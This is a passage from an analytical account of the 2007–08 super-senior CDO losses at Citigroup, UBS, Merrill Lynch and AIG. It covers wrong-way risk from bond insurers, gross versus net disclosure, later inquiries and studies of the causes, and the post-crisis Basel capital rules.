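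| Loss on the tranches | Total claims on the insurer | Share of each claim it can pay | The bank's loss before insurance | The bank's loss after insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 billion | 100% | $1 billion | 0 |
| 10% | $6 billion | 83% | $2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 20% | $12 billion | 42% | $4 billion | $2.3 billion |
| 30% | $18 billion | 28% | $6 billion | $4.3 billion |

At a 20% loss, the insurer owes $12 billion and cannot pay $7 billion of it. Its capital runs out once losses pass 8.3%, and the banks bear everything beyond that. The nominally full insurance is therefore worth about as much as protection on the first 8.3% of losses. UBS's AMPS trades also protected only against the first losses, but covered less, at 2% to 4%.

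A 20% loss was not an extreme assumption. Structured Credit Investor reported that Citigroup's analysts had estimated how much banks should write down super seniors if mortgage pools lost 13%. For deals from 2006 and 2007, the estimate was about 30% for CDOs of higher-rated bonds and 60% for mezzanine CDOs. The analysts expected almost no loss on older deals.

A bank can limit its exposure to both the security and the insurer and still miss the risk that the insurer will be unable to pay if the tranches fall sharply. The bank subtracts the insurance from its holding, so the tranche uses none of the limit on mortgage securities. The limit on the insurer usually depends on what the insurer owes today, which is nothing, or might owe within a year or so. To estimate the coming year, a risk manager might use the 0.01% daily volatility from the earlier example, which comes from the same calm price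 history that makes the tranches look safe. It implies that in 99 years out of 100 the tranches will fall by less than about 0.37%, or $74 million on $20 billion. An insurer with $5 billion of capital could pay that many times over, so the risk that it will fail to pay also looks small.

The bank could also go wrong by estimating the two dangers separately and multiplying them. The correct calculation is:

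chance of an uninsured loss = chance that the tranches lose heavily × chance that the insurer fails if they do

Suppose the bank estimates a 1% annual chance of a 20% loss and a 0.1% annual chance that the insurer fails. If the two events were independent, they would coincide once in 100,000 years. But in the example a 20% loss always bankrupts the insurer, so they coincide once in 100 years, a thousand times as often. The 0.1% estimate must also be too low, because the insurer's chance of failing is at least the 1% chance of the loss.

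To catch the problem, a bank would have had to test the tranche and the insurer under the same mortgage scenario, or cap the face value of the guarantees it accepted from each insurer. For the first method, the bank would also have needed to know the insurer's total guarantees, since the insurer's ability to pay one bank depended on what it owed the others.

In 2005 the Joint Forum, an international group of banking, securities and insurance supervisors, advised banks to make sure that AIG and the bond insurers could pay out on the protection they sold. But it found no evidence of hidden concentrations of risk. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the group was reassured by the bond insurers' expertise and observed that their risks were "primarily at the catastrophic or macroeconomic level". Banks holding insured super seniors would need the insurance mainly in a macroeconomic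 catastrophe, when the insurers themselves were most at risk.

### AIG Financial Products

AIG sold its swaps on super seniors through AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary run by Joseph Cassano. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission put the company's exposure to mortgage-related securities through these contracts at $79 billion. The portfolio grew fivefold between the end of 2004 and June 2006, and AIG hedged almost none of it.

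Some of the subsidiary's executives began to worry in 2005. Gary Gorton, the finance professor who had designed AIG's model for these swaps, had told one of them, Gene Park, that subprime and similar loans made up only a small part of the mortgages behind the CDOs. A colleague checked and found the share was far higher. Park and others then spent weeks consulting analysts at banks. The general view was that lenders had designed some of the mortgages to fail, but rising house prices would rescue the borrowers.

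Park objected to the fee and did not claim to know that prices would fall. He later told the commission, "I'm not getting paid enough to stand on these tracks." This argument was stronger than a forecast because it held even if a crash was unlikely. By February 2006 Park's group had persuaded Cassano to stop insuring CDOs of subprime mortgages, but AIG kept completing deals already in progress until July and kept the swaps it had already sold.

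AIG's withdrawal slowed the growth of its own risk. When Park told other firms that AIG was withdrawing, an investment banker replied that others would take its place. For a while they did, and Merrill Lynch turned to the bond insurers. But the banks also began to keep more super seniors without insurance, so much of the risk from new deals stayed with the banks that had made them. Gorton told the commission that the continued growth of the CDO business "just seemed kind of odd", given what AIG had concluded about the mortgages.

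Besides covering defaults, AIG's contracts could require it to give the bank cash or securities as collateral if the market value of an insured tranche fell, even if the tranche had not missed a payment. The bank could keep this collateral if AIG failed. If a tranche fell from $1 billion to $900 million, AIG could have to provide $100 million. On $79 billion of swaps, a 20% fall could require up to $15.8 billion, depending on each contract's terms.

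Collateral limits wrong-way risk for the bank that receives it, because the bank does not have to wait for the insurer to pay. Posting it also makes the insurer more likely to run out of cash. Park said neither he nor most of his colleagues had known about the collateral terms, and they had worried only about defaults. Cassano said he had known. Citigroup had made a similar mistake with its liquidity puts.

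The New York Times' *The Reckoning* (2008) reported that in August 2007 Cassano told investors he could foresee no loss on the swaps. He defended the statement before the commission in 2010. According to Life Insurance International, he said he had meant realised economic losses, not unrealised accounting losses, and argued that AIG had insured only super-senior tranches backed by diversified loans.

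The distinction is real, and Citigroup's executives drew it about their own write-downs. But it was a poor defence for AIG, which had agreed to post collateral based on market value. Even if AIG had been right about every eventual repayment, it could have run out of cash before the repayments came.

Goldman Sachs protected itself against AIG's failure by buying credit default swaps that would pay if AIG defaulted, and by betting against other securities and indices that would fall with the mortgage market. In 2007 it also valued mortgage securities much lower than other firms did. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *Early 2007* explains that such valuations could force sellers of protection to post more collateral. Goldman's example shows that a bank could see the danger at the time, but the whole banking system could not have escaped the risk in this way, because a swap on AIG still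 depends on another seller's ability to pay.

### ACA, Ambac and MBIA

Bond insurers had long insured mortgage securities and had once analysed the deals themselves. *The CDO Machine* counts Ambac and MBIA, two of the largest, among the firms with the greatest CDO losses, and explains that they had believed their own models and kept the risk of the tranches that seemed safest.

ACA Capital was a smaller insurer and, unusually, had a unit that managed CDOs and chose the mortgage securities that went into them. ACA had once kept much of the lowest tranche of its own deals, which gave it a reason to choose carefully, but it kept less as the boom went on. A bank that bought protection from ACA therefore depended on a company that could lose money on subprime CDOs both as an insurer and as an investor.

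ACA had lost its investment-grade rating by the time Merrill Lynch closed its accounts for 2007. Merrill wrote down its hedges with bond insurers by $3.1 billion in the last quarter. According to conference call notes published in *Merrill* (Calculated Risk, 2008), the entire write-down was for ACA, and Merrill no longer expected to recover any of what ACA owed it. The insurance had become nearly worthless when claims on the insured tranches were largest.

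Ambac lost $3.3 billion in the last quarter of 2007, according to The Bond Buyer's *Ambac Reports $3.3B Losses in 4Q*. The market value of its credit derivatives fell by $5.4 billion before tax, of which more than $1.1 billion reflected expected losses on CDOs that Ambac itself had downgraded to below investment grade. It was then planning to raise $1 billion of new capital.

The $1.1 billion was the loss Ambac expected to pay and the $5.4 billion was the fall in market value, the same distinction Cassano had drawn. Ambac's estimate may have been the better guide to eventual claims, or it may have lagged behind the market. Either way, a bank that held Ambac's guarantees could no longer value them as if payment were certain.

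### Merrill Lynch's growing stock

Merrill Lynch came to hold super seniors because it wanted to lead the CDO market. Dow Kim, who became co-president of its markets and investment banking business in 2003, had instructions to raise revenue where Merrill lagged its competitors. He hired Chris Ricciardi, whose group at Credit Suisse had sold more CDOs than any other, and Merrill rose from fifteenth place to second.

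Ricciardi left in February 2006. Former employees alleged in a legal complaint that Kim then told the team to do "whatever it takes" to reach first place. Kim could not recall specific conversations, but told the commission's staff that people should know Merrill was willing to commit its balance sheet. Merrill was the largest arranger of mortgage CDOs in both 2006 and 2007.

As ordinary investors lost interest, Merrill put hard-to-sell lower tranches into its other CDOs and used cash held by its synthetic CDOs, which were built from credit default swaps, to buy more. It increasingly kept the super-senior tranches.

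At first AIG insured many of Merrill's super-senior tranches, and Merrill became its third-largest customer for such swaps, after Goldman Sachs and Société Générale. After AIG stopped in 2006, Merrill bought cover from bond insurers. That summer Merrill's managers noticed that Citigroup was keeping super seniors at very thin margins, which made it easier to offer attractive returns on the lower tranches. Merrill responded by keeping more super seniors without insurance.

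AIG's withdrawal could have served as a warning to Merrill, because AIG had insured these deals for years and had just decided that the fee no longer covered the risk. Merrill's managers seem to have treated it only as a shortage of insurance, which they could solve by finding another insurer or doing without one. In September 2006, the month Merrill agreed to buy the subprime lender First Franklin, one of Merrill's own analysts warned that demand for subprime assets could dry up quickly and cut the bank's earnings.

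Kim ordered a general reduction in credit risk at the end of 2006, but by then Merrill had too many deals in progress. Like Citigroup and UBS, it had to keep growing amounts of super seniors in early 2007 because few others would buy them.

### What Stanley O'Neal knew

According to CNNMoney's *Merrill Lynch* (2009), Merrill's chief financial officer, Jeffrey Edwards, said on 17 July 2007 that aggressive risk management had put the firm in an exceptionally good position, and pointed to significant cuts in its "exposure to lower-rated segments of the market". He may have been right about the cuts, but Merrill could reduce its lower-rated holdings while its super-senior holdings grew, and any risk measure based on ratings would show an improvement.

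Five days later Merrill's executives first told the board about the retained CDOs. Dale Lattanzio, who co-headed fixed income in the Americas, had prepared a presentation on the position. Stanley O'Neal, the chief executive, told the commission that until this presentation he had not known Merrill was keeping super-senior tranches. According to the passage of the commission's report reproduced in Biloxi (2011), O'Neal was startled because he had assumed that customer demand drove the business and that Merrill would have stopped making the tranches if nobody wanted them.

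O'Neal's assumption was sensible for an ordinary product, but rising revenue from new CDOs could look like strong demand even while Merrill itself was the main buyer of the largest tranche. This is why a chief executive needs a figure for unsold stock. O'Neal gave his account after the losses, when it was in his interest to have known little. But it fits the date of the board meeting and resembles what happened at Citigroup and UBS, where top managers also learned of their banks' positions only in the summer of 2007.

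Lattanzio's presentation put the loss so far at only $73 million, and O'Neal said the analysis had not been enough to sound "alarm bells". But the size of the position was reason enough for alarm. Net exposure peaked at $32.2 billion in July, so a fall of a quarter in its value would have cost $8 billion, more than Merrill's 2006 profit of $7.5 billion. In the last quarter of the year alone, Merrill wrote down its CDOs by about 136 times the loss given in the presentation.

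Erik Sirri, who ran the trading and markets division of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told an audience of accountants that very few people had known what a super-senior mortgage CDO was before August 2007 (Sirri 2007, *Remarks Before the AICPA/FMD National Conference on the Securities Industry*). That is a fair excuse for an outside investor's ignorance, but a weak one for O'Neal's, because he headed the firm that made more of these CDOs than any other.

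### Gross and net figures

On 24 October, Merrill reported a third-quarter net loss of $2.3 billion after writing down $7.9 billion on mortgages and CDOs. It also disclosed its CDO exposure for the first time, at $15.2 billion. That was less than half of July's peak, because Merrill had sold or written down some of the position and bought more hedges. On a call with analysts, O'Neal and Edwards would not say how large the exposure was before hedges.

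According to the SEC, Merrill's gross holdings had reached $55 billion by September. The net figure, about $15 billion, was nearly $40 billion lower, presumably mostly because of hedges. If the sellers of a quarter of that protection had failed to pay, Merrill's exposure would have been about $25 billion. Analysts who had only the net figure could not make this calculation.

Merrill published more detail in January 2008. The first three rows of the table use the super-senior figures in ThinkAdvisor's *Merrill Lynch Reports $8.6 Billion Loss* (2008), which include gains and losses already recorded. The last row comes from Merrill Lynch's earnings release (2008) and also covers CDOs Merrill held for ordinary trading.

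| Merrill Lynch's mortgage CDOs | 28 September 2007 | 28 December 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Super seniors held | $46.1 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Hedges, mainly credit default swaps | $31.3 billion | $23.6 billion |
| Super seniors less hedges | $14.8 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Net exposure reported, including other CDO trading | $15.8 billion | $4.8 billion |

Merrill's reported net exposure fell by 70% in three months, to $4.8 billion, mostly because the bank wrote down $9.9 billion. The $4.8 billion figure depended on $23.6 billion of hedges, some of them from bond insurers that were losing money on the same mortgages.

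The hedges soon became a major source of losses. Merrill recorded these losses as credit valuation adjustments, which reduce the value of a contract to reflect the risk that the other party may not pay. Regulators later introduced a capital charge for these adjustments. Merrill's adjustment was $3.1 billion at the end of 2007, of which $2.6 billion related to super seniors. In the second quarter of 2008, Merrill lost another $3.5 billion on super seniors and $2.9 billion on hedges with bond insurers, according to the Risk.net article *Merrill Lynch startles market with end-of-day news on losses*.

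For each dollar Merrill wrote off on its CDOs, it wrote off about 31 cents on hedges with bond insurers in the last quarter of 2007 and about 83 cents in the second quarter of 2008. These ratios are rough because some of the hedges covered other kinds of debt. They are still consistent with wrong-way risk, because as the tranches lost value, Merrill's claims on the insurers grew and it became more doubtful that the insurers could pay them.

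The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission later referred Merrill's disclosures to the Justice Department. It alleged that O'Neal and Edwards had misled investors about the retained CDOs, their value and the firm's risk management (Martens and Martens, 2019, *The Criminal Case Against Merrill Lynch*). The referral was a request to investigate and did not establish that either man had broken the law.

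### AIG's rescue and the banks' defence

AIG could not meet its obligations in September 2008, and the government rescued it, at an eventual cost of $180 billion according to Life Insurance International. Later that year, a vehicle financed mainly by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York bought most of the CDOs that AIG had insured against losses. The purchase price plus the collateral the banks already held equaled the CDOs' full face value.

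A bank that had bought protection from AIG could argue that its hedge had worked, because it had reported no net exposure and lost nothing on the insured tranches. The banks deserve some credit for avoiding losses, because they had insisted on collateral and so held part of the money before AIG failed.

But the outcome does not show that AIG could have paid the rest from its own resources. ACA had also promised to cover Merrill's losses on super seniors, and no government made good on that promise. The two hedges would have looked alike in a report of net exposure, but they differed in their collateral and in the state's decision to rescue AIG and not ACA.

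Any traders who expected the government to save a company as large as AIG were relying on a political decision that no risk limit measured. That decision was far from certain, as the government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt in the same week. The government had reason to treat AIG differently partly because so many banks would have lost their insurance at once, during the crisis it was meant to cover.

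## What the inquiries and later studies blamed, 2008–2014

Citigroup, UBS and Merrill Lynch lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities, while some of their competitors lost far less. Regulators began to ask why in the autumn of 2007, and official inquiries and academic researchers studied the question for years afterwards. They considered four main explanations for the banks' large positions in securities that barely counted against their limits.

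One explanation is that ratings and VaR understated the risk and misled people who relied on them. Another is that bankers earned more as long as measured risk stayed low, so they had little reason to correct the measurements. Some investigators said risk managers lacked the standing to stop the traders. Many executives said nobody could have foreseen the fall in house prices. These explanations overlap but lead to different predictions.

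| Explanation | What should follow if it was the main cause |
|---|---|
| Measurement error | Banks with the same ratings and models held similar amounts, and better figures would have shrunk the positions |
| Incentives | Holdings were largest where pay, fees or cheap funding rewarded them most |
| Weak risk managers | Banks with more powerful risk managers held less and lost less |
| An unforeseeable fall | Well-run and badly run banks suffered alike |

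### Eleven firms compared

The most direct comparison of large firms is the Senior Supervisors Group's *Observations on Risk Management Practices during the Recent Market Turbulence* (2008). The group's seven regulators, from France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States, sent a questionnaire to eleven banks and securities firms that competed in the same markets but had fared differently. They met the firms' senior managers in November 2007 and discussed their findings with the industry in February 2008.

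The firms that did better distrusted the ratings on complex securities and had their own staff analyse the underlying assets. A few had models for valuing super seniors before the third quarter of 2007. These firms generally avoided large unexpected write-downs, because they could consider selling or hedging while that was still possible.

When prices became uncertain, some firms made a trading desk sell part of a position to find out what it would fetch. They also paid attention to disputes over collateral, which could reveal that the firm's own valuation was wrong. For example, a customer might value a security at 80 cents on the dollar when the firm valued it at 100. The better firms used the same value for a security whether they or a customer owned it.

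The firms with smaller losses looked at several measures of risk together, sometimes including the face value of positions before and after hedges. The firms with larger losses tended to rely on one measure, or on a few that shared the same assumptions, and some lost track of the total size of their holdings.

Timing also mattered. At some firms, managers raised concerns with top executives as early as the summer of 2006, which left up to a year to reduce positions or buy hedges. Affordable hedges had disappeared by the second quarter of 2007. Some of the firms that avoided large losses also asked their consumer lending businesses about default rates, and used the answers to decide how many mortgage bonds to hold for future CDOs. At Citigroup, by contrast, the CDO desk kept buying while the units that knew the mortgages best were pulling back from them.

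The treasury departments of the better firms charged each business for its promises to provide cash to outsiders. Some of these firms stayed out of SIVs or CDO warehousing because the possible demands for cash outweighed the profit.

The comparison has weaknesses. The Senior Supervisors Group did not name the firms or say how many of them followed each practice. Its members were assessing firms they had supervised themselves, and they knew which ones had lost money before judging how well each was run. A firm that had avoided losses by luck would probably still have described its internal discussions as excellent. The review also stopped at the end of 2007, before the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed.

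Whether a firm had a model for super seniors before the third quarter of 2007, or sold a few to test the price, is a matter of record. Claims about the quality of its discussions are more open to hindsight and deserve less weight.

### How far better measurement would have helped

The supervisors found strong evidence of measurement error. Some firms filled the gap in the price history of super-senior tranches with data from AAA corporate bonds. Those data could not show how abruptly a super-senior tranche loses value once the tranches beneath it have eroded.

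Several firms that took losses had also based the size of their stress-test shocks on the same price history as their VaR, so the stress tests gave them no new information.

Updating the data would have been a natural remedy. Firms told the supervisors that recalculating VaR with recent market prices raised it by about 10% to at least 200%, and in most cases by 30% to 80%. The next table applies such increases to the AAA security from the earlier example, with a VaR limit of $50 million.

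| Increase in measured risk | VaR of a $50 billion position | Largest position the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| None | $12 million | $215 billion |
| 30% | $15 million | $165 billion |
| 80% | $21 million | $119 billion |
| 200% | $35 million | $72 billion |

Even after the largest increase, the limit would have allowed more super seniors than UBS held. The comparison is rough, because the firms were describing their overall VaR, and a single security's risk could have risen much more. But VaR started so low that even tripling it would have made little difference.

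New price data would not have corrected the netting of hedges either. Several firms told the supervisors that their systems assigned zero net risk to negative basis trades, on the assumption that the prices of the bond and the protection on it would keep moving together. A bank could triple its estimate of each security's volatility and still get zero net risk for the pair.

Most firms had used VaR as a key indicator of risk, and most told the supervisors that it had worked as expected. They counted between two and sixteen days in the third quarter of 2007 on which losses exceeded VaR. The highest count matches the one UBS published.

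Measurement error explains how such large positions fitted under the limits better than it explains why nobody corrected the figures. The Senior Supervisors Group pointed out that the firms that trusted the ratings on super seniors had much more sophisticated ways of assessing credit in their other businesses. These firms knew how to question a rating but had not done so for some of their largest holdings.

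### What banks gained by holding the tranches

Erel, Nadauld and Stulz (2012), in *Why Did Holdings of Highly Rated Securitization Tranches Differ So Much*, found that most American banks held hardly any AAA tranches. These tranches paid more than other AAA debt, so if banks had simply trusted the ratings, most should have held plenty.

The researchers studied 231 publicly traded American bank holding companies, each with at least $1 billion of assets. The banks did not report their highly rated securitisation tranches separately, so the researchers inferred these holdings from regulatory filings, which grouped securities by the risk weight used to calculate capital. They took the groups that included tranches rated A or higher and subtracted everything that the government or its agencies had issued or guaranteed. They then added mortgage securities from the banks' trading accounts and, in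 broader estimates, CDOs and off-balance-sheet vehicles.

| Banks at the end of 2006 | Highly rated tranches as a share of total assets |
|---|---|
| Median bank | Less than 0.2% |
| Average bank | About 1.3% |
| Average bank with a large trading business | About 5% |
| The same, including off-balance-sheet vehicles | 6.6% |
| Citigroup, including off-balance-sheet vehicles | 10.7%, or about $201 billion |

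Citigroup's total was more than twice its Tier 1 capital, although it is an upper estimate because the vehicles also held other assets.

The best predictor of a bank's holdings of highly rated tranches was whether it created such securities itself. After allowing for size and other characteristics, the 49 banks that securitised loans held about 1.5 percentage points more of their assets in these tranches than other banks did, or $1.5 billion more for a bank with $100 billion of assets. They did not hold significantly more mortgage securities from government agencies, so a general preference for mortgages does not fully explain the result.

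Erel and colleagues offer two reasons why a bank selling a new security might keep the top tranche, although economic theory suggests it should keep the riskiest one to show buyers that it trusts the loans. First, under American capital rules that took effect in 2002, a bank needed a dollar of capital for each dollar of the bottom tranche, but only 1.6 cents for each dollar of a AAA tranche. Second, keeping only the bottom tranche would do little to reassure buyers of the top one, who fear that a great many loans will default at once. The bottom tranche becomes more valuable if the loans tend to default together, because that also raises the chance that hardly any will default.

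A bank may also hold bonds for simpler reasons, because it needs a stock of them to put in the CDOs it makes or because it thinks it understands them better than other investors do. The data cannot separate these motives, or distinguish the tranches a bank had created from those it had bought.

The researchers found no link between a bank's holdings and its top executives' pay incentives. This counts against the theory that chief executives bought the tranches to raise the value of their own shares and options. But the researchers had no data on the pay of traders, who made the day-to-day buying decisions. The link with securitisation could also reflect incentives, since Citigroup and UBS had kept many of their super-senior tranches so that fee-earning deals could close.

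Capital rules alone do not explain the pattern. Banks had to hold five times as much capital against a AAA corporate bond as against a AAA tranche, yet the typical bank did not use this advantage. Size does not explain it either, because the share of assets in these tranches rose with a bank's size only up to about $50 billion of assets. This fits poorly with the theory that the largest banks bought the tranches because they expected a government rescue in a crisis.

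The study is also relevant to Citigroup's claim that it had meant to sell its super-senior tranches but the market froze before it could. The banks' holdings of highly rated tranches jumped in dollar terms in 2007, but their total assets also grew, so the share held in these tranches hardly changed. There is little sign that the banks as a group had a sudden buildup of unsold securities.

These findings apply only indirectly to the largest losses, because the sample contained no investment banks such as Merrill Lynch. The estimates also include tranches backed by credit cards and car loans, which did relatively well in the crisis. The figures for CDOs are incomplete.

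The Senior Supervisors Group's *Risk Management Lessons from the Global Banking Crisis of 2008* (2009) reported that many firms acknowledged they would not have built up so many hard-to-sell assets if they had charged their desks properly for funding. For the report, regulators from seven countries, now including Canada and Japan, interviewed managers at thirteen large firms in late 2008 and at fifteen in the first half of 2009. At UBS, a proper charge could have made the super-senior trade unprofitable even if nobody doubted the rating.

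The tranches' low measured risk probably went largely unquestioned because it produced fees, revenue and bonuses, and few people stood to gain by challenging it. This explanation does not require bankers to have known the tranches were dangerous and hidden it, and the Swiss inquiry found no evidence that they did so at UBS.

### The standing of risk managers

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that dramatic failures of corporate governance and risk management at many large institutions were a key cause of the crisis. Its members thought firms had let mathematical models replace judgment, so that "risk management became risk justification". Citigroup's chief executive told them that a position of tens of billions of dollars in highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention".

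The remark is damning, but it does not show which explanation is right. A chief executive who believes a security cannot lose money has no reason to take an interest in it, however powerful the risk managers are. The commission also mostly studied firms that had got into trouble, so its evidence cannot show whether firms with stronger risk managers did better.

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, tested this with 72 large American bank holding companies, which owned 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They combined six facts about each bank into an index:

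- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- how much that person earned compared with the chief executive
- whether an independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than the average

They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to weight the six facts by how closely the facts moved together, so they did not have to decide themselves which mattered most.

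The main measure of risk was a bank's average share-price fall on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, which had a mean of 4.7%. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller such falls in 2007 and 2008, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also followed by smaller falls the next, even when each bank was compared with itself over time.

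This is good evidence that banks with stronger risk functions suffered less. It is harder to establish that the risk managers were the reason, because a cautious bank might both appoint a powerful risk officer and take fewer risks. The banks hit hardest in the Russian crisis of 1998 had weaker risk functions over the next eleven years, and did not strengthen them more than other banks. This suggests that some banks had a more aggressive culture. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests and concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not explain the whole result, but they accepted that the two causes were very difficult to separate. A later survey of the research, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* (2015), also treats causality as unresolved, and notes limited evidence that a bank's wider governance determines how strong its risk function is.

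The evidence on the tranches themselves is weaker still. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), an earlier version of the study, reported that banks with a high index in 2006 had less exposure to mortgage securities without government backing. Erel and colleagues found no relation between the same index and holdings of highly rated tranches. Both results may be right, since the studies measured different holdings and controlled for different bank characteristics. Together they only modestly support the idea that powerful risk managers kept banks out of AAA mortgage debt.

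A plausible reason is that the index measures a risk officer's rank and pay and the board's supervision, but not whether the risk officer has the right figures. A well-paid chief risk officer who trusts the AAA rating will stop a trader from buying junk bonds but allow purchases of super-senior tranches.

The trend over time also fits this explanation poorly, because banks gave risk managers more formal authority in the same years in which they built up their mortgage holdings. The share of banks in the sample with a chief risk officer rose from 40% in 1994 to 100% by 2008, and the average index rose from 0.48 in 1994 to 0.73 in 2009.

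In 2008 the firms did not cite the independence of their risk managers as a problem, but the Senior Supervisors Group found that risk managers at the firms in greater difficulty had less contact with the businesses. In its October 2009 report the group was much more critical, concluding that the people who brought in revenue clearly had more status and influence than those who controlled risk. Several senior managers admitted that their firms had taken different risks from those their boards believed they were taking.

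For the second report, the regulators also asked twenty firms to compare their practices with 188 recommendations and observations from industry and official studies.

| Subject | Firms out of 20 that considered themselves fully in line |
|---|---|
| Roles and responsibilities in governance | 20 |
| Internal coordination and communication | 20 |
| Role of the chief risk officer | 16 |
| Identifying concentrations of risk | 7 |
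| Range of scenarios in stress tests | 7 |
| Assessing new products | 7 |

The supervisors thought even these ratings too favourable, partly because some firms had given themselves full credit for changes they had only planned. The order of the ratings is probably more reliable than the totals. A firm can give its chief risk officer a new title and a committee seat within weeks, but it may have to connect computer systems left over from several mergers to find out how much it would lose on American mortgages across all its businesses. Two years after the crisis began, thirteen of the twenty firms did not consider themselves fully able to identify such concentrations.

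### Whether anyone could have foreseen it

The majority of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission rejected the claim that no one could have foreseen the crisis. They cited the rapid growth of risky lending, the unsustainable rise in house prices and widespread reports of predatory lending, and they blamed regulators for not using powers they already had.

Three of the commission's members, Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, dissented in *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They accused the majority of listing everything that had gone wrong without separating causes from side effects, and thought it had focused too much on American regulation. Large financial firms had also failed in Iceland, Spain, Germany and the United Kingdom, in many cases under stricter rules than those in the United States. Several countries had housing bubbles although they made little use of American-style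 securitisation. The dissenters therefore looked for causes common to both sides of the Atlantic, beginning with the large supply of cheap money from countries such as China and the oil exporters.

Their objection is a strong argument against any account that depends on American deregulation, but a much weaker defense of the banks. The dissenters' own list of ten causes included managers building up enormous concentrations of housing risk, in some cases by knowingly betting on rising prices and in others by paying too little attention.

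Failures in many countries do not show that the danger was impossible to see. IKB, Sachsen LB and UBS had different supervisors from Citigroup, but all four held highly rated securities and were subject to capital rules with common international roots. If a shared way of counting risk was at fault, one would expect banks to fail under many regimes. The dissenters themselves gave more weight to inadequate international capital and liquidity standards because of the failures in Europe.

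A cause common to all banks cannot explain why some did so much better than others. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that their results cast doubt on the idea that a "hundred year flood" struck every bank in the same way. They are right that the damage was uneven, but a bank could escape it without any foresight. The median bank in the Erel study held almost no highly rated tranches, most likely because it had never been in the business.

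Firms that were in the business and cut back provide better evidence. Some of the eleven firms had identified the main risks by mid-2006, and AIG stopped agreeing to insure new subprime CDOs that year. Luck may have helped even these firms, and some managers warned the supervisors not to conclude too much from hedges that had worked in a single crisis.

Executives could fairly call the scale of the crisis a surprise, since hardly anyone predicted how far house prices would fall or how quickly the markets would seize up. The least convincing part of their defence is the assumption that they could have done nothing without such a forecast. The more successful firms looked at the loans, sold a few tranches or added up their gross holdings without one.

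Risk managers told the Senior Supervisors Group that the larger the shocks they proposed for stress tests, the less plausible business heads and senior managers found them. A bank that acted only on scenarios its managers found believable was bound to remain exposed to events they could not foresee.

### Whether a ceiling on face value would have prevented the losses

A notional limit avoids that argument because it does not depend on a scenario. After their losses, several firms told the supervisors that returning to simple notional limits was useful. The table estimates the effect of a $10 billion ceiling on super seniors, assuming that each bank would have lost the same share of the smaller position.

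| Bank and period | Super seniors | Share lost | Actual loss | Loss with a $10 billion ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citigroup, last quarter of 2007 | $43 billion | 33% | $14.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| UBS, to mid-2008 | About $50 billion | 43% | $21.7 billion | $4.3 billion |

Such a ceiling would have prevented most of the loss at both banks, but it is hard to explain why either would have set it at $10 billion. Managers who believed that super seniors could hardly lose money would have thought that figure far too cautious. Citigroup limited the face value of super seniors on one desk, but the head of that desk usually asked for higher limits each year, and the bank still ended up with $43 billion.

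A ceiling also works only if managers enforce it. The firms that did better kept to their limits more strictly. At some of the firms with large losses, the supervisors thought that business units might have freely exceeded their balance-sheet limits. In takeover lending, some firms ignored their own limits as loan terms became riskier, while others with the same information cut back.

A notional limit could fail because measurement error made a high ceiling look safe or because incentives created constant pressure to raise it. A ceiling tied to the bank's capital would have been harder to argue away. Banks commonly cap their lending to a single borrower or industry even when they do not expect a default, because they might be wrong. The Senior Supervisors Group found that in several cases firms had not applied these ordinary credit limits to their CDO businesses.

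A ceiling at one bank might only have moved the tranches elsewhere, as happened when AIG stopped selling protection and other firms took its place. If all the large arrangers had adopted low ceilings, many CDOs would never have closed, because no one would have held their top tranche. That would have reduced total risk, but no bank could have done this alone, and each had a reason to wait for its competitors to go first.

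The ceiling would also have had to cover every way of holding the same risk, because Citigroup kept accumulating super-senior tranches outright after its treasury capped the liquidity puts.

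## How rules changed after 2008, and exposures missed since

After the crisis, regulators wrote rules for trading positions, hedges, off-balance-sheet vehicles and promises of liquidity, so that a bank could not avoid one rule by holding the same risk in another form. Most of these rules came from the Basel Committee, the international group of bank supervisors behind Basel I. They mainly set minimum levels of capital or liquid assets, which make an exposure more expensive but seldom cap it, and banks still choose most of their own trading limits.

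### Capital for a super senior in the trading book

Before the crisis, banks could use their own VaR models to set the capital charge for a super senior in the trading book. The Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Basel II market risk framework* (2009), known as Basel 2.5, largely replaced the modelled charge for the risks particular to a securitisation tranche with fixed percentages based on the tranche's rating. A CDO made of mortgage securities counted as a resecuritisation, for which the charge on a AAA tranche was 3.2%, twice that for an ordinary securitisation.

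The table compares the rules for an unhedged $1 billion super senior. The VaR row uses the earlier example's daily volatility of 0.01%, which gives a ten-day 99% VaR of $0.74 million. The old rules multiplied this figure by at least three. The last column assumes a margin of 0.2 percentage points, or $2 million a year.

| Rule | Calculation | Capital | Annual return on capital |
|---|---|---|---|
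| VaR model, before Basel 2.5 | 3 × $0.74 million | $2.2 million | 90% |
| Basel 2.5, AAA resecuritisation | 3.2% of value | $32 million | 6% |
| Basel securitisation rules from 2018 | 100% risk weight × 8% | $80 million | 2.5% |
| Leverage ratio | 3% of value | $30 million | 7% |

Under Basel 2.5, a downgrade also raised the charge steeply, to 18% for a BBB tranche and 52% for a BB one. The rules allowed a hedge to cancel a position completely only if the two would always move in opposite directions by about the same amount. Protection on 3% of a tranche, as in UBS's AMPS trades, could not meet that condition.

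The capital charge on UBS's $50 billion of super seniors would have risen from about $110 million to $1.6 billion under Basel 2.5 and $4 billion under the 2018 rules. Even $4 billion would have covered less than a fifth of the $21.7 billion that UBS lost. The higher charge would probably have protected the bank by making the trade unprofitable, since few desks would tie up $80 million of capital on a $1 billion position to earn $2 million a year.

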